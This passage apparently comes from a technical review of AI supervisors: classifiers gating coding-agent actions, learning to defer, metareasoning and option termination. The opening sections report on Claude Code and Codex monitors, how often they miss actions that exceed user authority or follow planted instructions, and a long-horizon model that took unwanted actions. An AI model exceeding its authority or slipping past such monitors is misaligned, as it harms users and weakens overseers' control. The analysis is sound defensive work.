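Developers of coding agents have therefore used a second language model as the supervisor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that sorts actions by how much damage they could do. A fixed list allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project are also allowed because the user can review them through version control. These edits are the nearest equivalent to a recoverable set, since mistakes in them can usually be corrected. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

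The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and the tool output to keep out hostile instructions from web pages and files. This makes the classifier more independent but gives it less information, so it sometimes can't determine where the agent found the name of something the agent is about to delete.

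Each action first meets a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only if this filter objects does the model reason about the action at length. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
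| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The reasoning stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The 17% figure is the most realistic of these but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

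Whether such a supervisor is good enough depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and a careful reviewer would surely do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

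Its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The error rates depend heavily on the test. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, the miss rate was 12%, and it fell to 7% after Anthropic improved the system. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, reports much higher miss rates in a stress test of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority, and 70% when the count included only the kinds of action that reach the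 classifier. The test used an older model, and another language model did most of the judging, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest that a classifier can be good at spotting obvious danger but poor at judging what a vague request permits.

OpenAI has a similar supervisor for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate model reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why the reviewer is separate in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in internal use. In artificial tests, it blocked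 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the agent continue after a block, usually by looking for a safer method, until too many actions are blocked. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's documentation, a Codex user can approve a single retry of a blocked action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

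These classifiers are trained networks, unlike a hard-wired braking rule. But their developers write the criteria they apply, and the classifiers do not learn while the agent works.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The supervisor detects 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It then makes 9 correct stops and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Out of 109 stops, only 9 are correct, or about 8%. In general,

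share of correct stops = p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

where p is the proportion of actions that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Different improvements have very different effects on this share:

| Supervisor | Correct stops | False stops | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detects every dangerous action | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.4% | 9 | 40 | 18% |
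| Examines only 720 actions, including all 10 dangerous ones | 9 | 7 | 56% |

The 720 in the last row comes from an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 needed review. The reviewer blocked 7 of those 720. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the blocked cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Limiting what an agent can do without permission therefore also makes the alarms more informative, provided that the dangerous actions lie outside the limit.

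False alarms matter most when a person has to deal with them. If all 109 stops went to people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would reject about 1 of the 9 dangerous actions. Letting the agent look for another method first avoids much of this problem, because a false alarm then leads to one retry instead of taking up a person's attention.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss a series of acceptable steps that add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, after a model built to work for very long periods took unwanted actions, the company paused internal use of it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more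 of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no error rates.

Monitoring whole sessions also changes the base rate. If the 10,000 actions came from 100 sessions and each dangerous action fell in a different one, 10% of the sessions would be dangerous. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms per session, the monitor would stop 9 dangerous sessions and about one harmless one. Real error rates may well be higher for long sessions, because the monitor has to process much more. It may also detect the danger only after several steps have taken effect. Pausing the session then won't prevent the damage unless someone can undo those steps.

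## Deciding when to hand a case to someone else

A gate that blocks an action leaves the job undone. If a network is unsure about an X-ray, for example, the hospital still needs it read, so the supervisor needs a rule for handing such cases to someone else.

A system that abstains gives no answer, and its design doesn't specify what happens to the case next. A system that defers hands the case to a specified person or system, such as the radiologist on duty. A system that escalates hands it to a more expensive person or model, as when a small language model passes hard questions to a larger one. The user may not learn which model answered. Mao (2025) treats abstention as a special case of deferral in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, with a single expert whose use carries the same penalty for every case.

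The rejector is a function r that either passes case x to someone else (r(x) = 1) or lets the model answer it (r(x) = 0). Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow studied the problem for character recognition in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a second paper in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

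1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the model should answer only when it assigns its answer a probability of at least 80%. No other rule that uses the same probabilities has a lower expected loss. The total loss is a sum over cases, and each decision changes only its own term, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case minimizes the expected total.

The rule requires the true probability of being right, which a network's confidence only estimates. If a network is 90% confident on cases it gets right 75% of the time, it will answer them all at c = 0.2, although it should pass them on. Designers also often have no figure for c. In selective classification, they instead fix the coverage, the share of cases the network answers, for example at 80%, and set the confidence threshold that produces it.

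### Deferring to an expert who can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case it passes on, but a human expert makes more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

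Madras and colleagues named their alternative learning to defer. Its objective is the loss of the whole system, here with an added cost c for each request to the expert:

L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · ℓ(model) + r(x) · ( ℓ(expert) + c ) ]

Each decision again affects only its own term, so the best rejector compares the two terms case by case. It defers when

expected loss of the model > expected loss of the expert + c

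*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for a classifier that is already trained and credits it to Chow.

If the model is 85% likely to be right on a case and the expert 92%, the model's expected loss is 0.15 and the expert's is 0.08. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking the expert, deferring has a total expected loss of 0.13, which is lower than the model's. With a penalty of 0.10, the total rises to 0.18, and the model should keep the case. The two choices are equal when the penalty is 0.07, the difference between the two error rates.

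When some errors are worse than others, deferring to a person can be better even if the model is very sure of its answer. Suppose a missed disease carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, and the model gives a patient a 5% chance of having the disease. Its best answer is "healthy", which is 95% likely to be right but has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A doctor who misses 10% of the sick and wrongly alarms 5% of the healthy has an expected loss of about 0.10 on such a patient. Deferring is worthwhile if consulting the doctor adds a loss of no more than about 0.40. If both errors carried a loss of 1, the doctor's expected loss would be 0.0525 and the model's 0.05, so the model should keep the case even if consulting the doctor added no loss.

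### Training a rejector

The deferral rule compares two quantities that are unknown for a new case, so a rejector has to estimate them, or at least which is larger, from past cases. Each training record contains an input x, the correct label y and the expert's answer m.

The obvious objective is the number of mistakes the system makes, using the model's answer where r = 0 and the expert's where r = 1. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero. When an answer does flip, the count jumps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add that the objective is not convex and is computationally hard to optimise, so no simple search method will find its minimum either.

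Madras and colleagues smoothed the problem by giving the rejector a probability of deferring, π, instead of a yes or no. The loss for each case is then (1 − π) times the model's loss plus π times the expert's. They compare this to a mixture of experts in which the designers can train only one expert, because the other is a person or a closed system. Their experiments simulated three versions of the second decision-maker, one very accurate, one strongly biased, and one unreliable on some groups.

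Mozannar and Sontag used a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count of mistakes. They gave the classifier one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary labels. The network turns its scores into shares q that add up to 1, and the loss for one record is

loss = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which raises the share of the correct label. The second term raises the share of "defer" only on records where the expert was right, because 1[m = y] is 1 on those records and 0 otherwise.

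Averaged over many similar cases, this loss is smallest when each label's share is proportional to its probability and the share of "defer" is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. In the earlier example, these probabilities are 0.85 for the best label, 0.15 for the other labels combined and 0.92 for the expert, which add up to 1.92. The best label's share is therefore 0.85/1.92 = 0.44, and that of "defer" is 0.92/1.92 = 0.48. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers, as it should when there is no penalty for asking the expert. Mozannar and Sontag show that the same method can include such a penalty.

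They also let the designer weight the first term by a number α on records the expert got right. With α below 1, the classifier uses less of its capacity on cases the expert can handle and more on those the expert gets wrong.

### What a consistent loss guarantees

A surrogate loss is useful only if reducing it also reduces the real loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call a surrogate Bayes-consistent if, whenever the surrogate loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their deferral loss does too.

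Plausible surrogate losses can fail this requirement. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, consider a system that chooses an expert and also whether to request extra information for that expert. Suppose the first expert incurs a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second incurs 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without the information. One natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. Its exponential version scores each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are that expert's penalties without and with the information. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from the loss function.

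Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Realizable H-consistency applies to the limited set of models that a designer actually uses. It requires that if some model in that set makes no deferral errors, minimising the surrogate within the set will find one that makes none. Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property, although it is Bayes-consistent. Losses with both properties were developed for one expert in 2024, and Mao and colleagues extended them to several experts.

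A proved bound can be loose. For a standard deferral surrogate, Montreuil and colleagues show that the excess deferral loss is at most 2√(Cu), where u is the excess surrogate loss and C is the largest possible cost of a decision. With C = 1 and a surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum, the bound allows an excess deferral loss of 0.2, which is more than the model's error rate in the example above. To guarantee 0.05, the surrogate loss would have to be within 0.0006 of its minimum. Real systems may do much better than the bound, but only a test on new cases can show whether they do.

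### Joint training and finished classifiers

The method with an extra output trains the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag explain the advantage with two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. The classifier can only separate the labels with a straight line, which works in the smaller group but not in the larger one. A classifier trained alone minimizes errors over both groups and probably fits neither. If the rejector is trained at the same time, it can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can fit the smaller group well.

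That specialisation makes the classifier a poor substitute for an absent expert. As a partial remedy, Madras and colleagues suggest stopping the rejector's gradient from flowing back into the classifier, so that the classifier stays a good predictor by itself. Gradient routing uses the same technique to control which weights learn from an example.

The alternative is to keep a trained classifier unchanged and add a rejector afterwards. In the simplest version, the designer sets two thresholds on the classifier's score. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and defers everything in between. A rejector that uses only this score cannot learn which kinds of case the expert handles well. To do that, it also needs the input, or a second model that predicts when the expert will be right.

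Soen and colleagues note that retraining a large model can be too expensive, so adding a rejector is the practical option. Their method compares two reweighted versions of the data, one that gives more weight to cases the model does well on and one that gives more weight to cases the expert does well on. It defers a case that is more typical of the expert's version. The method was competitive with existing ones and more robust to corrupted data. A designer can also change how often it defers by moving a threshold, without any retraining.

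The two approaches differ in how separate the rejector is from the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag's rejector is an extra output of the classifier, and one loss trains both. The system defers only if the score for "defer" is at least as high as the score of every label, so a wrong label can prevent deferral by scoring higher. A rejector added to a frozen classifier has its own weights and is trained separately. It also draws on the record of the expert's past answers, which the classifier did not produce.

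### Several experts and limited budgets

With several experts, the case should go to the one with the lowest expected error plus fee. Suppose the model has an expected error of 0.15 on a case and no fee. A general doctor has an error of 0.10 and a fee of 0.02, for a total of 0.12. A specialist has an error of 0.04 and a fee of 0.10, for a total of 0.14, so the case goes to the general doctor. If a test with a fee of 0.03 would lower the general doctor's error to 0.05, the best choice is to add the test, for a total of 0.10. Montreuil and colleagues train a system to choose both the expert and the information before it receives the information.

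Training such a system is expensive in itself. The standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case, as DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, point out. With five experts and 10,000 cases, that makes 50,000 answers, just to learn how to consult experts less often. Their algorithm asks at most one expert per case:

1. It keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the answers seen so far.
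2. For each new case, it picks one expert at random and measures how much the remaining rules disagree about that expert.
3. It consults the expert with a probability that grows with the disagreement.
4. It gives each answer a weight that makes up for the answers it didn't request, and discards the rules that now fit badly.

The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries, and the saving grew with the number of experts. It requires a known correct label for every training case, and in medicine, getting those labels may be the most expensive part.

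Montreuil and colleagues deal with another gap in the records, where the training data include only some of the purchasable information. Their reference is one expert whose answer without extra information is available for every case. The system learns how often the reference fails, and how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and another option fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, that option's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Cases with missing information still help, because they improve the estimate of how often the reference fails.

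With complete records, this method had the lowest average loss on two datasets at every price of information they tried. They measured this on the same development data they had used to choose the reference expert, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new cases.

### Experts whose skill drifts

Most deferral methods assume that an expert is equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. A model that cleared 78% of healthy patients at every hour and was otherwise as good as the radiologists should hand cases over early in the morning and decide them itself late in the morning.

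Mou and colleagues gave the rejector a memory, a recurrent network that takes as input the current case and whether the expert was right on earlier deferred cases. They compared it with a standard rejector without information about time. All the experts in the table are simulated, and those for the everyday images follow the accuracy curves of two real annotators.

| Task and expert | Standard rejector | Rejector with memory |
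|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, annotator with a sharp decline | 90.38% correct | 93.70% correct |
| Everyday images, annotator with the smallest gain | 93.93% correct | 94.84% correct |
| Hate speech, expert in steady decline | 90.70% correct | 92.05% correct |
| Chest X-rays, expert who tires over each day | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |

The X-ray result probably overstates the benefit in a hospital, because the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart. The image result has better support, because Mou and colleagues also replayed the real answers of three annotators and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to the simulated ones. The smallest gain could be due to chance, since there were only 200 answers from each annotator.

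Most of the improvement came from accounting for position in the sequence, not from observing the expert. A rejector with a separate rule for each position did about as well as the one with memory. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the memory version's performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but even during a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy, it added only 0.58 points for the annotator with the sharp decline. Where fatigue follows a regular daily pattern, a fixed schedule might therefore achieve most of the gain.

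The system also gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so once it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor staff, and that a model which takes over whenever it rates the expert as unreliable reduces human oversight when that rating may be wrong. They want experts to still be able to override the model.

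### Deferral in medical diagnosis

Medical researchers have tested deferral mainly on existing scans and records. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the deferral decision. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, their system deferred 36% of patients to doctors, compared with 69% for learning to defer without that measure. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, which combines the share of sick patients found with the share of alarms that are correct.

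CoDoC, a well-known system of this kind published by Dvijotham and colleagues in 2023, uses a predictive model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the model and the radiologist. A later system for staging liver fibrosis (scarring) takes a similar approach. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early fibrosis. A decision model then divided the cases between them.

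On the Obuchowski index, a measure related to the AUC for diseases with several stages, the combined system scored 0.92 on an internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones. It reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7–92.0%. The best argument for deferral here is that the model and the radiologist have different strengths, and each receives the cases that suit them. But accuracy on a test set doesn't measure how well radiologists would perform if they saw only the hardest 20% of cases every day.

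### Accuracy gaps between groups

A system that passes on its uncertain cases usually becomes more accurate on the rest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this average improvement can hide a growing gap in accuracy between groups. They trained standard classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with pleural effusion already had a chest tube or another device. A model can learn to look for the device and then miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

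As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage (the share of cases the model answers) from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-off group fell as coverage shrank, because the model was more often wrong when it was confident.

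Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. For margins that follow a bell curve, they prove that a higher threshold raises accuracy in a group where the model is right more than half of the time and lowers it where the model is right less than half of the time. The table works this out for three invented groups whose margins have the same spread, with a threshold of one standard deviation:

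| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Share the model still answers | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 33% | 32% |

To reduce these disparities, Jones and colleagues made the model perform more evenly across groups before it abstained, by training it to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. With this method, called group DRO, abstaining improved accuracy in every group at similar rates. But it requires each person's group during training, which developers often don't know. Other researchers, including Schreuder and Chzhen in 2021, whose work Mao lists, have since designed abstention rules to avoid such disparities from the start.

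These results cover only the cases that the model keeps. An expert answers the deferred cases, which can shrink the accuracy gap between groups overall even when the gap grows among the kept cases. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of the deferred cases in both group A and group C. The whole system is then right on 93% of group A and 71% of group C. That gap of 22 points is half the original 44, although the gap among the kept cases has grown to 64. If the expert is biased against group C, deferral may instead widen the overall gap, and Madras and colleagues argue that a less biased model should then defer fewer of that group's cases. An evaluation therefore has to report each group's accuracy both for the whole system and for the cases that the model keeps.

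### Whether the receiver is better on the deferred cases

An expert's average accuracy is a poor predictor of her accuracy on deferred cases, because a rejector doesn't pick cases at random. Suppose an expert is right on 98% of easy cases and 68% of hard ones, and a fifth of all cases are hard. Her average is 92%. If the model is right on 75% of the hard cases, deferring them to her lowers accuracy on those cases by 7 points, even if the model's overall average is well below hers. Designers therefore have to measure the expert's accuracy on the cases the rejector would send.

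Workload also undermines the calculation, because the deferral rule treats each case separately while a person's attention is shared among all of them. Suppose the model is right on 85% of the cases in question, and a doctor is right on 92% when she reads 100 a day but only 84% when she reads 200. Deferring 100 cases a day avoids 7 errors, but deferring 200 adds 2. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline over a long session of approving agents' commands.

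A designer can meet a daily limit on deferred cases by raising c until the number fits. The doctor then receives the cases where she is expected to help most, which are not always those where the model has the lowest confidence.

A receiver who sees the model's answer first and relies on it too much becomes less accurate. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the deferred cases and a doctor, working alone, is right on 90%. If she adopts the model's answer half the time, her accuracy falls to 75%. The liver study warns that showing AI results directly can bias radiologists without their noticing, while senior radiologists may put their own judgement first. A deferral system can avoid the bias by hiding the model's answer, but the doctor then loses any useful information in it.

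Finally, the designer needs records of the expert's answers, and the available records may be unrepresentative. If a hospital has sent only its hardest cases to a specialist, she will look less accurate on record than she would be on ordinary cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the answers of many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but pooling hides the individual strengths that make it worthwhile to defer to a particular person.

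A worse problem arises when the expert's own answers serve as the correct labels, because the expert is then right on every record by definition. In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the best share for "defer" becomes one half, and no label's share can exceed that, so a fully trained system would defer every case if asking the expert carried no penalty. To learn where the expert is wrong, the designer needs correct answers from another source, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease, for at least a sample of cases.

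## Supervisors that are themselves trained

Some designers train the supervisor because they have no formula for how long a program should plan before it acts, or for when a robot should switch to its next goal, whereas engineers can write a braking rule in advance from a car's calculated stopping distance. Rejectors are a simple case, because they learn from past records which cases to pass on. A meta-controller usually has a harder job, since it makes a series of decisions whose consequences may not appear until many steps later.

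### The value of computation

The basic theory comes from *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Thinking takes time, so a program should keep thinking only while the expected gain exceeds the cost:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the best action now − cost

Suppose a program choosing between two routes rates A at 0.70 and B at 0.60. Simulating B has a 15% chance of showing that B is really worth 0.90, and otherwise confirms that A is better. The expected gain is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.02, the expected net gain is 0.01, so the program should simulate B. Simulating a third route next has only a 5% chance of finding an improvement of 0.20. The expected gain is 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 reduction, so the program should stop and act. Running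 both simulations would reduce the payoff by 0.04 for an expected gain of 0.04, leaving no expected net gain.

Liu (1999), summarizing a book chapter by Russell and Wefald in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, writes that computing is not worthwhile when the loss from the time spent exceeds the gain, or when no result could change the choice. If no simulation result could raise B above 0.70, running the simulation has no value even if it takes no time, so uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to keep computing.

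The rule is hard to apply because a program has to estimate the gain before doing the computation. Judging one step at a time can also make it stop too early. Suppose a simulation gains only 0.01 by itself but makes possible another that gains 0.05. Together they gain 0.06, which exceeds the 0.04 penalty for running them, yet a program that evaluates each step separately stops before the first. It could evaluate whole sequences of computations, but that also takes computation. A supervisor can instead learn through training, from many finished attempts, how much further computation usually helps.

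### Learning when to stop planning

An early example is the work of Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it follows the theory closely. A simulated spaceship had to reach its mothership in exactly 11 time steps, among planets whose gravity bent its path, with enough fuel to fire its thrusters only once. The agent worked in a loop:

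1. The controlled network proposes a direction and strength for the thrust.
2. The supervisor chooses "execute" or "ponder".
3. If it chooses "ponder", a model called an expert predicts where the thrust would take the ship. The prediction goes into a memory, and the controlled network uses it to propose a better thrust.
4. If it chooses "execute", the ship fires its thrusters and the episode ends.

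The supervisor's training minimised the total loss

L_total = L_task + Σ τ

where L_task measures how far the ship ends up from its target, and τ is the price of each consultation of an expert. The number of consultations is a whole number, so the total loss has no gradient with respect to it. Hamrick and colleagues therefore trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning, with a policy gradient. The controlled network and the memory were trained on the task loss alone, so only the supervisor's training penalised the use of computation.

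In the hardest scenes, which had five planets, the average task loss without planning was 0.583. A fixed number of planning steps reduced it to 0.068 when the expert was an exact simulator, and to 0.117 when the expert was a neural network that had learned to predict the ship's whole path. The supervisor improved on the fixed number by planning longer in difficult scenes and acting sooner in easy ones. Over a range of penalties for planning, its total loss was a median of 15% lower than that of the best fixed-length planner with the exact simulator, and 11% lower with the learned one.

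The supervisor did less well when it also had to choose between a reliable expert and a poor one. It usually picked the reliable expert, but only 9% of the versions, each trained with different penalties, did better than the best fixed-length planner. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a bonus in the training that encouraged varied choices. When the penalty for pondering is very high, the best policy is to act immediately every time, but the bonus made the supervisor ponder occasionally. Such bonuses are common in reinforcement learning because they prevent a policy from settling too early, but they also make some of a supervisor's decisions random.

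### Agent57's choice between exploring and exploiting

A meta-controller can also determine what experience a network learns from. *Agent57* (2020) describes a system for playing 57 Atari video games, a standard test of reinforcement learning at the time. In some of these games, points come quickly and an agent should pursue them. In others, the first point comes after a long search, so an agent that only pursues points never finds any.

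Agent57 learned a family of 32 policies with different degrees of curiosity. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a follow-up, gives the reward for policy j as

r_j = r_e + β_j · r_i

where r_e is the reward from the game and r_i an extra reward for reaching something new. With β = 0, a policy plays only for points. With β = 0.3, reaching a new room with a novelty reward of 1 is worth 0.3 points even if the game pays nothing. The policies also differ in their discount factor.

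In Agent57, a bandit algorithm chose which policy would play the next episode, dividing episodes between trying different policies and using the one that had done best so far. It compared policies by the total reward each had earned per episode. Because the policies kept learning, one that earned nothing at first could become the best later, so the bandit had to keep adjusting its estimates.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The bandit was one of three changes to an earlier agent, so it accounts for only part of the improvement. The bandit's main advantage as a supervisor is that it monitors the game score, which comes from outside the network and which the network cannot raise just by being confident.

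### Options and why they collapse

Agent57's meta-controller chose once per episode. A robot that has to fetch a cup, open a door and return needs to change policies within an episode, though not at every movement of a joint. Researchers call a policy that runs for a while and then stops an option. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) gives the standard definition, which has three parts:

- a set of situations in which the option can start
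- a policy that selects actions while the option runs
- a termination function β(s), the probability that the option stops in situation s

When an option stops, a higher-level policy selects the next one. The termination function therefore acts as a supervisor, because it determines when one behaviour ends and another may begin.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a way to learn the options' policies and termination functions from reward. The update for the termination function depends on the advantage of the current option o:

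A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the expected future reward from continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the expected future reward from choosing again. The advantage is Q(s, o) − V(s). *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that a positive advantage lowers the probability of stopping, so the option runs longer, and a negative advantage raises it.

Choosing afresh can mean choosing the same option again. If the higher-level policy always takes the best option, V(s), the value of choosing afresh, equals the highest Q, so no option can have a positive advantage. Suppose continuing to reach for a cup is worth 4.9 and switching to a grasp is worth 5.0. The advantage of reaching is −0.1, so the update raises its probability of stopping. When reaching is the best option, its advantage is 0 and the update leaves that probability unchanged. The update can therefore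 raise the probability of stopping but never lower it, which *When Do Options Help?* (2026) identifies as the reason learned termination functions drift towards 1.

The options then last a single step and are no different from ordinary actions. *The Option-Critic Architecture* already reported that options tend to get shorter during training, and attributed this to the objective. In theory, an agent can solve any such task perfectly by choosing one action at a time, so maximising reward does not favour longer options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, also describes the opposite collapse, in which one option runs through every episode and the others go unused, which also leaves the agent without a useful switch.

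The task score may not reveal any of this. With eight learned options, option-critic beat DQN, a well-known agent without options, in three Atari games. But an agent can perform well even if its switch does nothing, so a supervisor's developers have to look at when it switches.

The usual remedy adds a constant c, the deliberation cost, to the advantage. With c = 0.2, the advantage of reaching for the cup changes from −0.1 to 0.1, so the update makes the option last longer. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets c as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one. It plays the same role as the cost of a computation in Russell and Wefald's theory. But someone has to choose c. If it is too small, the options still get shorter, and if it is larger than any difference in value between them, the agent never switches.

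Other remedies avoid a fixed penalty for switching options. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* makes the penalty adaptive. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) has the higher-level policy choose an option and its duration together. Running an option for eight steps has the same effect as running it twice for four steps each, so a bonus for varied choices should keep longer durations in use alongside shorter ones.

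*When Do Options Help?* questions whether a termination function trained to maximise reward can help at all. It analyses a rule that stops an option whenever its estimated value is no higher than the value of choosing afresh. If the rule and the higher-level policy use different estimates, the reward lost can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of steps. When the agent chooses afresh at every step, the loss grows only a little faster than the square root of that number. The loss may be smaller on typical tasks, but the result suggests that a useful switch needs some training signal other than reward.

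### A metacontroller for a frozen model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) found such a signal in the prediction of actions. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained a network to predict what other agents would do next, froze it, and then trained a second network, which they call a metacontroller, to steer it.

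The tasks required an agent to visit coloured locations in a given order while avoiding walls. In one version, the agent moved between squares in a grid world. In the other, it controlled each joint of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The first network, the base model, learned to predict each next action in recordings of agents that already knew how to do such tasks, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' current goals.

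The base model nevertheless learned to represent those goals. Kobayashi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and found that the classifiers could identify which location an agent was heading for. They could also change the goal by changing the activations:

e ← e + U·e

e is the list of activations at one layer, and U is a table of numbers, called a controller, that alters them. One controller made the model head for blue and another made it head for red. The controllers worked best in the middle layers. When the researchers switched on the right controllers by hand in the right order, the model often completed sequences of goals that were longer than those it had seen in training and in new orders.

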